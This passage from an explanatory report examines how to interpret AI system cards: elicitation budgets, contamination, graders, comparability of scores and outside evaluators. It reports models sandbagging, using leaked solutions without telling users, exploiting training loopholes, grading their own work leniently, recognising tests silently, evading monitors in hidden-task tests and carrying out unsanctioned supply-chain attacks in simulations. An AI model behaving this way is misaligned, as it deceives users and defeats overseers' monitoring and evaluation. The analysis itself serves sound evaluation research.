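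Computing budget can matter even more, as the sevenfold gain in time horizon on UK AISI's puzzles showed. When Anthropic checked its training tasks for loopholes, it likewise found that weaker models with much more computing time and better prompts caught more of the loopholes that stronger models later exploited. Some of the apparent difference between two generations may therefore come from how much computing time and prompting effort testers put into each model.

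### One attempt or five

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.328 ≈ 67%

Both numbers are correct descriptions of the same model, and the higher one matters most when failed attempts cost an attacker nothing.

The calculation fails if the model's successes cluster on certain tasks. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, but it solves only 20% of the tasks even after five attempts at each. Real tests usually fall between these cases. On Irregular's ten long scenarios, for example, OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts but failed every attempt at one scenario.

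### Imperfect test versions and faulty questions

A helpful-only model, which has had its refusals removed, can still have other problems. Anthropic suspects that some faults in scientific reasoning were worse in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 than in the released model. Expert red-teamers, who mostly worked with the helpful-only version, found estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the released model too, and hasn't published a measurement of the difference between the two versions.

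OpenAI's results show no consistent gap between Astra's helpful-only version and its ordinary one. The helpful-only version did worse on the SHP2 protein test, but slightly better on the coronavirus test, by 0.45 to 0.42, and on the test of how bacterial viruses evolve. OpenAI uses the better score each time, which is a sensible precaution, though it also favors whichever version scored higher by chance.

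Flaws in a test can make scores too low. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, an older test of research ability, partly because it found problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions, so even a perfect model would have scored below 100%.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models can underperform when asked to, and existing checks don't reliably catch it. This doesn't show that they do it unasked.

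Anthropic used another model to check 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's automated biology and cyber tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found none that would have affected the results. The sample was large enough, since sandbagging too rare to appear in 800 transcripts would hardly change a score. The reviewer is the weak point because it may not be able to tell a deliberate mistake from an accidental one.

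### Contamination and leaked clues

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test's answers or something close to them. OpenAI describes a clear case from ExploitBench. Testers gave Astra the description and the fix for a flaw published in 2023, and it failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. ExploitBench gives full marks for running unauthorized code, so the score doesn't reflect Astra's failure to exploit the flaw it was given. ExploitGym checks for the intended flaw and is designed to reject exploits that use a different one.

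A model that remembers old software flaws can help an attacker whose target hasn't installed its updates. A test score that reflects this recall is misleading mainly when it is taken as evidence that the model can exploit flaws it has never seen.

Contamination's effect on Astra's score is harder to estimate. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post based on OpenAI's announcement, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version rebuilt with recent flaws. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 100% allows five attempts at each flaw, while the 39% may be the success rate of single attempts. If it is, five independent attempts could raise it to as much as 1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%, and most of the drop could come from how OpenAI counted successes.

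Mythos 5.1's ExploitBench score may have the same problem, because the benchmark came out in May 2026 and Anthropic says the model's knowledge cutoff is June. The benchmark reruns each attack with the program's memory arranged differently, so an attack that relies on a memorized address will fail, but the model could still succeed with a memorized technique.

The test itself can also leak a clue. In one of the protein tests that OpenAI retired, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that the correct answer was always exactly one protein. But a variable name in the test's software contained "single_true", and some versions of the model from partway through training understood what it meant.

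Five proteins can form 31 non-empty sets, so if only the exact set earns credit, a model guessing at random would be right about 3% of the time. With the clue that only one protein is correct, it would be right 20% of the time, two-thirds of OpenAI's former threshold of 30%. The finished Astra scored 0%, so the leak didn't inflate its result. A score below random guessing is strange, and may reflect how Astra answered, perhaps by naming several proteins or none, more than its knowledge of biology.

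### Shortcuts and lenient graders

Models often use shortcuts without mentioning them. Anthropic put the solutions to some coding tasks somewhere in the files, for instance in an earlier version of the code. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic was testing honesty, but the same behavior can inflate scores on ability tests, because a grader that checks only whether the code works would count a leaked solution as a full success.

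As models improve, they can find new loopholes in tests. When Anthropic audited the tasks it used to train models to operate a computer, it found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it easy. It had missed these faults partly because it checked the tasks with older models that couldn't find them. Successful cheating is much rarer in other settings. In a large group of coding tasks used in training, Mythos 5.1 gained from cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

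Graders make errors too, especially when the grader is also a model. On ExploitGym, Anthropic has each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. In a separate experiment, Mythos 5.1 graded examples of bad behavior slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had produced them. The difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, so it probably changed few ExploitGym verdicts, but an independent judge would remove the doubt.

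### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually measure it by having another model read the reasoning that the tested model writes before it answers, and counting how often it mentions a test. Such counts vary a great deal with the setting:

| Model | Setting | Share of runs that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo Research's scenarios | 50.6% |
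| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | Apollo Research's scenarios | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | Apollo Research's scenarios | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| A mix of models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

OpenAI's card for Astra includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Apollo built scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and Astra misbehaved at low rates. Apollo concluded that these rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

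The replayed tasks are more realistic. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. The last row of the table is a useful baseline because it shows that models occasionally suspect a test during real work. A model that always suspected a test would have a high count even if it couldn't tell tests from real use.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested or graded misses any awareness it doesn't write down. Anthropic therefore also uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported a lonely user for many months and never mentioned a grader, but according to the tool's output, it was internally treating the conversation as a scored exercise. Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that already looked concerning, so these findings show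 that silent awareness exists but not how common it is.

Several recent models have shown more awareness that they are being tested. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behavior so far. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings, reports an increase of about 30% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic attributed that rise more to extra refusals and new ways of wording them than to a change in how the model reasoned about tests. Mythos 5.1 was in line with its predecessors.

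Developers can check whether spoken awareness of being tested explains a result by leaving out the runs that contain it. In the replayed tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 53% less often than Sol. Without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, the figure was about 57%, so spoken awareness doesn't account for Astra's better behavior there, though silent awareness still could.

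These are all tests of behavior, where awareness of being tested tends to make a model look safer. The effect on tests of dangerous ability is less predictable, because a model that recognizes the test might try harder, hold back or give up. On some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that decides a task is impossible might stop too soon.

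### What developers can correct

Developers can fix some errors and rerun the test, but for others they can only work out the most the score could be off by.

| Error | Usual direction | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked clue | Too high | Remove it and rerun the test |
| Faulty question or grader | Either | Repair it and rerun the test |
| Contamination | Too high | Compare with results on new or unpublished material |
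| Refusals | Too low | Use a helpful-only model, or count refusals as correct to get an upper bound |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Treat the score as a lower bound and try larger budgets |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Look for signs of it, without a reliable bound |
| Evaluation awareness | Unclear | Make tests more realistic and compare runs with and without it |

Correcting a score works best when developers can see what is wrong with the test. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, couldn't reliably trace an attack to the right part of the code. OpenAI added a second model that checks whether repairing that part would stop the attack. OpenAI also applies a length penalty on its health benchmarks to correct a known bias toward long answers. On one benchmark, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the penalty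 reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Contamination is harder to correct, because a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model. A test on new material avoids the problem, but if the new questions are also harder, the drop in the score will overstate the contamination. There is no upper limit on how far weak elicitation can understate a model's ability. If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model can probably do better. A score that has leveled off is more reassuring, though a new tool might raise it.

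Readers can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel, because the sizes of the errors are unknown and change from one model to the next. For example, two hypothetical models would both succeed 60% of the time under ideal conditions. Weak elicitation lowers the first model's score by 20 points and contamination raises it by 5, so it scores 45%. Testers have better prompts for the second model, so weak elicitation lowers its score by only 5 points, but contamination from its newer training data adds 15, so it scores 70%. The second model scores 25 points higher even though the two are equally able.

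Opposite errors of the same size don't cancel out if they affect different conclusions. OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity would be wrong if contamination had inflated the cyber results, and its finding that Astra is below Critical in biology would be wrong if weak elicitation had lowered the biology results.

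## Can results be compared across generations and developers?

Readers use system cards to compare a new model's score with an older model's on the same test, to compare successive models with the same risk level, and to compare the levels that different developers assign. Score comparisons work well when the testing conditions stay the same, but those conditions often change. Levels are less informative because a model can improve a great deal without changing level, and each developer defines its own levels.

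### What has to stay fixed

A gap between two scores measures a difference between two models only if nothing else changed. Six conditions matter most:

| Condition | Recent example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Questions | Anthropic added problems to CoBench, its test of diagnosing research problems, between August and September 2026 |
| Grader and scoring rule | OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring between the cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
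| Tools and environment | The updated ExploitGym keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software packages |
| Budget | On ExploitGym, OpenAI limits tokens but not time, and Anthropic allows two or six hours |
| Refusal rule | OpenAI counts refusals as correct in its adjusted scores, and SecureBio leaves them out |
| Model version | OpenAI's comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released |

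OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard's more closely and updated the software that runs the test. Together, these changes raised scores slightly. Comparing Sol's score from its own card with Astra's from the newer card would therefore wrongly credit Astra with part of that rise.

SEC-bench Pro changed more. OpenAI used the public grader for Sol's card and its own corrected version for Astra's. OpenAI also suggested that the test's maintainer adopt the correction, which could shift public scores too. The latest version of the test includes Linux tasks as well, but OpenAI stayed with the May version, which covers 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. "SEC-bench Pro" can therefore refer to at least three different tests.

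In its chapter on harmful requests, OpenAI warns readers not to compare its new results directly with scores from earlier cards unless the new tables repeat those scores. It cites changes in policies, graders and data, a reason that applies equally to tests of dangerous capabilities.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking even when the tasks are the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, gives two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark the work against a rubric, but trails it 1,785 to 1,800 on Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Effort settings also vary within the page's table, with Fable 5.2 at extra-high and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium on one coding test.

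### One virology test, several scores

Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models, then compared results from the old and new versions. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version but trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these shifts meaningful, which is reasonable, but it means that neither ranking of the two models is meaningful either.

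The update can also mislead anyone who reads the cards in order. On the new version, Mythos 5.1 scored three points higher than Opus 5. But comparing Opus 5's 59% on the old version with Mythos 5.1's 58% on the new one suggests a slight decline.

Astra has three scores on the test. OpenAI reports 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with refusals counted as right. SecureBio left refusals out and got 57.8%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so Astra is behind, ahead or level, depending on which score is used. None of these comparisons is clean, because Anthropic took several of its scores on tests of this kind from an earlier helpful-only version, which refuses much less.

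The refusal rule doesn't explain all of the variation in Astra's scores. Leaving refusals out of OpenAI's figures gives about 60%, two points more than SecureBio found using the same rule. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model, which could explain the gap, as could chance or any other differences in setup.

### How large a gap has to be

OpenAI's version of the test has 322 questions. A different set of 322 equally hard questions would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For a score near 56% it is:

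√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

A comparison involves two uncertain scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 3.9 points (2.8 × √2). By the usual 95% standard, a gap has to be about 7.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table applies both figures to reported results, assuming that every tester used about 322 questions:

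| Comparison | Scores | Change | More than 2.8 points? | More than 7.7 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 48.3% to 57.4% | +9.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, old version | 47% to 59% | +12 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio | About 52% to 57.8% | About +6 | Yes | No |
| Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, new version | 55% to 58% | +3 | Barely | No |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | 57.8% to about 61% | About +3 | Barely | No |
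| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, new version | 59% to 58% | −1 | No | No |

The gains up to mid-2026 are clear, but the later ones are too small to establish from the totals alone. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Anterola and colleagues' list of approximate scores for several generations. They put Opus 4.6 at about 42%, six points below the figure in the table, so a secondhand list can introduce errors as large as the gains a reader is trying to measure.

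The 7.7-point requirement is stricter than necessary when two models answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for both doesn't affect the gap. A three-point lead is about ten questions out of 322. If the models' results differed on only ten questions and the newer model got all ten right, the improvement would almost certainly be real. If their results differed on 100 questions, of which the newer model got 55 right and the older one 45, chance would easily explain the lead. Developers could settle many such cases by publishing the number of questions on which two models' results differ, without revealing the questions.

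### Two tests of viral shells

Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold for predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, and Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's. But the companies asked for different things:

| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers | 5,000 | None |
| Shells to predict | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| What the model predicts | How efficiently each shell packages DNA | The probability that each shell assembles |
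| Resources | Web search and output from a protein model | A graphics processor, with no internet or protein model |
| Measure | Rank correlation | AUROC |
| Threshold | 0.600, based on expert guidance | The score of the free protein model ESM-2 |
| Result | Astra scored 0.528 | Mythos 5.1 beat ESM-2 |

Anthropic's task is harder in one respect, because the model gets no examples and has to rely on what it already knows about proteins and viruses, whereas OpenAI's 5,000 examples let a model train a program to find patterns in the measurements. But Anthropic's threshold is much easier to reach. ESM-2 scored only 0.288 on OpenAI's test, so Astra too would have passed if the threshold had been to beat ESM-2.

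The measures also use different scales. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen working shell than to a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC but 0 on rank correlation. If the measurements followed a bell curve and half the shells counted as working, Astra's rank correlation of 0.528 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.75, and ESM-2's 0.288 to about 0.64. A reader might therefore think a model with an AUROC of 0.75 was far better than one with a rank correlation of 0.528, even though their predictions could be equally good.

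The results don't conflict, since Astra can be better than a simple protein model and still fall short of the level that worries OpenAI's experts. To find out which model is better at the task, someone would have to give both the same shells, resources and scoring rule.

### The same level on successive models

Models at the same capability level can differ widely in ability, because a level covers everything from its own threshold up to the next. Anthropic has treated its leading models as having at least CB-1 ability, or the equivalent under its older policy, since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anterola and colleagues put Opus 4's virology score at about 35%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% sixteen months later. The testing conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain the 23-point gap.

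Safeguards can change while the level stays the same. Anthropic applies wider restrictions on dual-use biology to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than to Opus 5, although it treats all three as CB-1. The restrictions are therefore a better guide than the label to how the company's concern has grown.

OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity also covers models with widely different capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High, completed about 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a cyber range from the UK AI Security Institute, and never finished it. GPT-5.5, which was also treated as High, averaged 22 steps and finished in two of ten attempts.

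### Two developers in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues use two models from April 2026 to show how risk levels can mislead when compared across developers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, with safeguards and a trusted-access program. By the paper's figures, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in two. Mythos Preview triggered no cyber threshold because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't have one.

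Anthropic restricted the release anyway. Someone who looked only at formal levels would have seen a cyber warning on GPT-5.5 but none on a model that was at least as capable and that Anthropic considered too risky for general release.

The paper overstates Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's six completions came from a later version of the model. The version tested in April finished three times, compared with two for GPT-5.5. If the two were equally capable, chance alone would put Mythos Preview ahead by at least one about half the time. GPT-5.5 was also slightly ahead on the institute's expert-level puzzles. The paper's argument requires only that the two models were roughly equal, which the evidence supports.

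Anterola and colleagues also present GPT-5.5's rating as a case where a test result clearly crossed a preset trigger. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, even though that model couldn't finish the range, so the rating can't have originated with the two completions.

The formal threshold still made a difference. OpenAI had committed in advance to strong safeguards for any model it rated High, whereas Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic's decision was arguably more cautious, but outsiders had no rule for predicting what the company would do with its next model.

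### Rerunning older models

When a test changes, the most direct remedy is to run older models on the new version, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Readers can then link results across the change. Opus 5 gained 12 points over Opus 4.8 on the old virology test, and Mythos 5.1 gained three over Opus 5 on the new one, which suggests a total gain of about 15 points. That total combines the errors of both comparisons, so its standard error is about 5.5 points if the errors are independent. A one-point gain also may not represent the same improvement on both versions.

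Developers can also keep the old measure when they add a new one. Since Mythos 5, Anthropic has reported two extra scores on its RNA task because these distinguish better between recent models. It still applies its thresholds to the original scores, so readers can compare those results with the ones in earlier cards.

Developers usually rerun evaluations on only one or two earlier models, and OpenAI may test a later version of an old model than the one people first used. Helpful-only versions are especially hard to compare because outsiders can't obtain them and a developer may have removed the refusals differently each time.

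A rerun measures different things depending on which conditions the developer restores. When the test is whether a model can evade a monitor, using the same monitor for every model is better for measuring capability, and using the monitor in place at the time is better for judging risk. On LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests of completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, apparently against the same monitor. But Anthropic has replaced the monitor it uses in practice, Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview evaded the old monitor 15% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 evaded the new one 22% of the time without extended thinking and 13.9% with it. The model became better at hiding, but the danger to the company changed less because its monitoring had also improved.

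### Shared outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute's range is useful because an outside tester can give models from several developers the same tasks, tools and budget. Anterola and colleagues propose using the range as a minimum trigger for stronger safeguards at every company. A model would reach the trigger if its completion rate was distinguishable from zero over a number of attempts fixed in advance, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have reached it.

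To avoid relying on a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval. For two completions in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. But with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so the rule amounts to "at least one completion". A model that truly finishes 5% of the time would trigger it in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. Kimi K3, which finished once, would trigger it just as the American models with six or seven completions would. To guard against luck, Anterola and colleagues would have to require the lower end to exceed a positive rate, such as 5%, but they rejected a specific rate because companies could dispute it.

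Developers can report results on the same benchmark but use different tasks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench appears in results from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic lists 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for a model called GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks. The two Mythos scores, almost 15 points apart, are probably comparable. The near-tie between Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Cyber is uninformative, because one set of tasks may be much harder than the other.

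Refusals can distort comparisons even when models take the same test and are scored by the same rule. In one round of biology tests, SecureBio found that a new model had the highest virology score yet but ranked behind Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 on human pathogens and molecular biology. Those two older models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, and SecureBio scored them only on the rest. If a test had 200 questions, a model that refused 90% would be scored on only 20, with a standard error of about 11 points. A ranking that excludes refused questions should therefore show how many questions each model answered.

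### Capability indices

A capability index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark. In a standard form of the method, the predicted score is:

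score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, the two models can be compared through their results on B. The index can outlast individual benchmarks, since researchers can add harder ones as the old ones become saturated.

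Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, from internal results. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, and estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The two indices use different benchmarks, so readers can't compare an AECI score with one from Epoch's public leaderboard.

| Model | AECI, September 2026 | 95% interval |
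|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain. Anthropic also recalculates every model's score when it adds new results, so old figures shift slightly. Mythos Preview's score of about 161 in April and Mythos 5's score of 159.46 in September come from different calculations, and the gap between them is well within the uncertainty, so the lower score is not evidence of a decline.

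An index may be more useful for measuring the pace of progress than for ranking neighboring models. Anterola and colleagues propose an industry-wide threshold for AI research: progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. They apply it to Mythos Preview, which scored 161, or 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had 134 days earlier:

16 ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points per year

The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points per year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before. This ratio is sensitive to small errors in Mythos Preview's score. It would be 2.0 if the true score were 157 and 3.3 if it were 165. All three ratios are below five, so the verdict is more secure than the exact ratio.

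The authors acknowledge other weaknesses. They read the scores off a chart, and a company could slow its apparent progress by delaying a release. More computing power or better tools might raise new models' scores more than old ones'. But the authors cite evidence that the rate of progress doesn't depend much on which benchmarks go into the index.

An index is a limited guide to danger, mainly because it averages over many abilities, most of them harmless. For example, Opus 5 scores slightly above Mythos 5 on AECI, but Mythos 5 is much better at building exploits on Anthropic's Firefox test.

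## Who checks what developers report?

Several outside organizations test frontier models around the time of release, and a few groups of researchers grade how clearly developers report their own tests. Laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure. But Brundage (2026) finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Outside evaluators mostly run their own tests instead of repeating the developer's, so their results can support or undermine a card's conclusion but rarely confirm its scores.

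### The evaluators and their access

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that the institute has run since November 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Open Philanthropy notes that the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Both governments belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is trying to agree on common methods. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance for third-party evaluators. NIST has also started a program that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

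The main private evaluators specialize. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, SecureBio tests biological ability and safeguards, and Irregular tests cyber ability. All three need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output, though the developer may supply a helpful-only model or switch off its classifiers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change everything. Deeper access makes it easier to find abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, but it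 also gives the evaluator more confidential information that could leak.

Evaluators often get little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand, but the team did not systematically test whether users could get around the model's refusals. METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half of the code's 20.

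A longer window causes delay, and the developer may also keep changing the model while the evaluator works on an old version. Safeguards change even more easily. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' refusal scores shift from one day to the next as companies adjust their systems, so results from a test before release may not apply to the product a month later. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is also no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models.

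### What UK AISI could say about Astra

The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an example of a narrow outside finding. UK AISI ran four tests related to monitoring and concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Monitoring depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra could solve much harder math problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

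The institute did not claim that Astra evades monitors. It could not complete its agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks over many steps, so it had less evidence about how these abilities would work in practice. It also warned that contamination might have inflated the math result and that limited testing time had made the analysis shallower. A reader told only that "UK AISI tested Astra" might assume that the institute had checked and approved OpenAI's monitoring.

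Important findings can also come out after the card. On September 28, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had published Astra's card 25 days earlier, describing the model as better aligned than Sol. Both results can be correct, since they come from different situations, but readers who rely only on the card will miss UK AISI's finding.

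### Who publishes the findings, and what stays unconfirmed

Developers usually summarize outside evaluators' results in their own cards and choose what to include. UK AISI, METR, SecureBio and Irregular also publish their own accounts. SecureBio does so partly to keep its findings from being taken out of context. It lets a developer read a report before publication and request the removal of confidential business information, but not of unfavorable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It accepts payment for some assessments, but it discloses the payment and never makes it depend on the result.

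Some outside testing is described too vaguely for readers to follow up. In its Grok 4 card, xAI cites "third-party testing" as evidence that the model is less able than a human professional to carry out whole cyberattacks, but names neither the tester nor the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each benchmark score by whether the developer, an outsider or both together reported it, and flagging scores that only the developer has reported.

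Even a good evaluator has to take some things on trust. It may not know what was in the training data, how much effort the developer put into its own tests, or whether the released model behaves like the version it tested. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Most outsiders get less than that, but METR was still relying on OpenAI's own account of those results.

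### What a card should disclose about a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 items in six groups. It grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could score well if the developer described it fully.

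| Group | What the card should disclose | Why it matters to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, the results that would raise or remove concern, and a sample question | Without these, nobody can tell whether a score is alarming or what skill it measures |
| Test design | The number and type of questions, the scoring rule, and how people or models graded the answers | A five-point gain on 60 questions is only three questions, and a lenient grader can produce it |
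| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | A low score may come from refusals or weak prompting |
| Performance | Average or best scores, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | The reader can judge whether chance explains a difference |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they did, and how their test differed from the model's | "Better than experts" depends on which experts, and on what they had to do |
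| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements | The reader can check the reasoning and later hold the company to it |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two authors graded the card separately, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment. Some of the standard's items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so only 23 count.

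Sixteen of the 23 items were each partly or fully met by at least one card, but no single card came close to meeting 16 for any one test. OpenAI's best result was 11 of the 20 applicable items, Anthropic's was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No card met the other seven items, which included printing a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

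Reed and colleagues give an example of how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single answer. Under SecureBio's stricter all-or-nothing marking, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's card named the format but didn't explain that it might hide an improvement.

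All three cards came out before STREAM did, so the grades are a baseline and don't assess current practice. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting some of the missing context. Astra's card gives the number of questions, the human baseline, the indicative threshold and the score with and without refusals for each of its four High biology tests. But it has no sample question from those tests and doesn't specify what result would change the High rating.

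### Developers that publish little

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers disclose about their tests. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the tests each company reports, the methods it describes and any risk level it assigns. In the July 2025 edition, it found that Meta gave minimal detail and no quantitative results for biology. A later edition from the Future of Life Institute covers eight developers:

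| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Deception and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed, partly in a separate paper |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Benchmark scores | Benchmark scores | None | Benchmark scores |
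| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned without details | Some description | None | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None | None | None | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None | None | None | None |

"None" means that the institute found no disclosed tests, so a company may have run some privately. For models whose developers publish nothing, outside tests may be the only evidence.

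A few scores with little explanation can also be hard to interpret. xAI's seven-page card for Grok 4 reports two virology scores, 60% through the programming interface and 71% in the consumer product, without explaining the gap. It compares them with the virologists' average on the full test, although xAI used only the questions without images.

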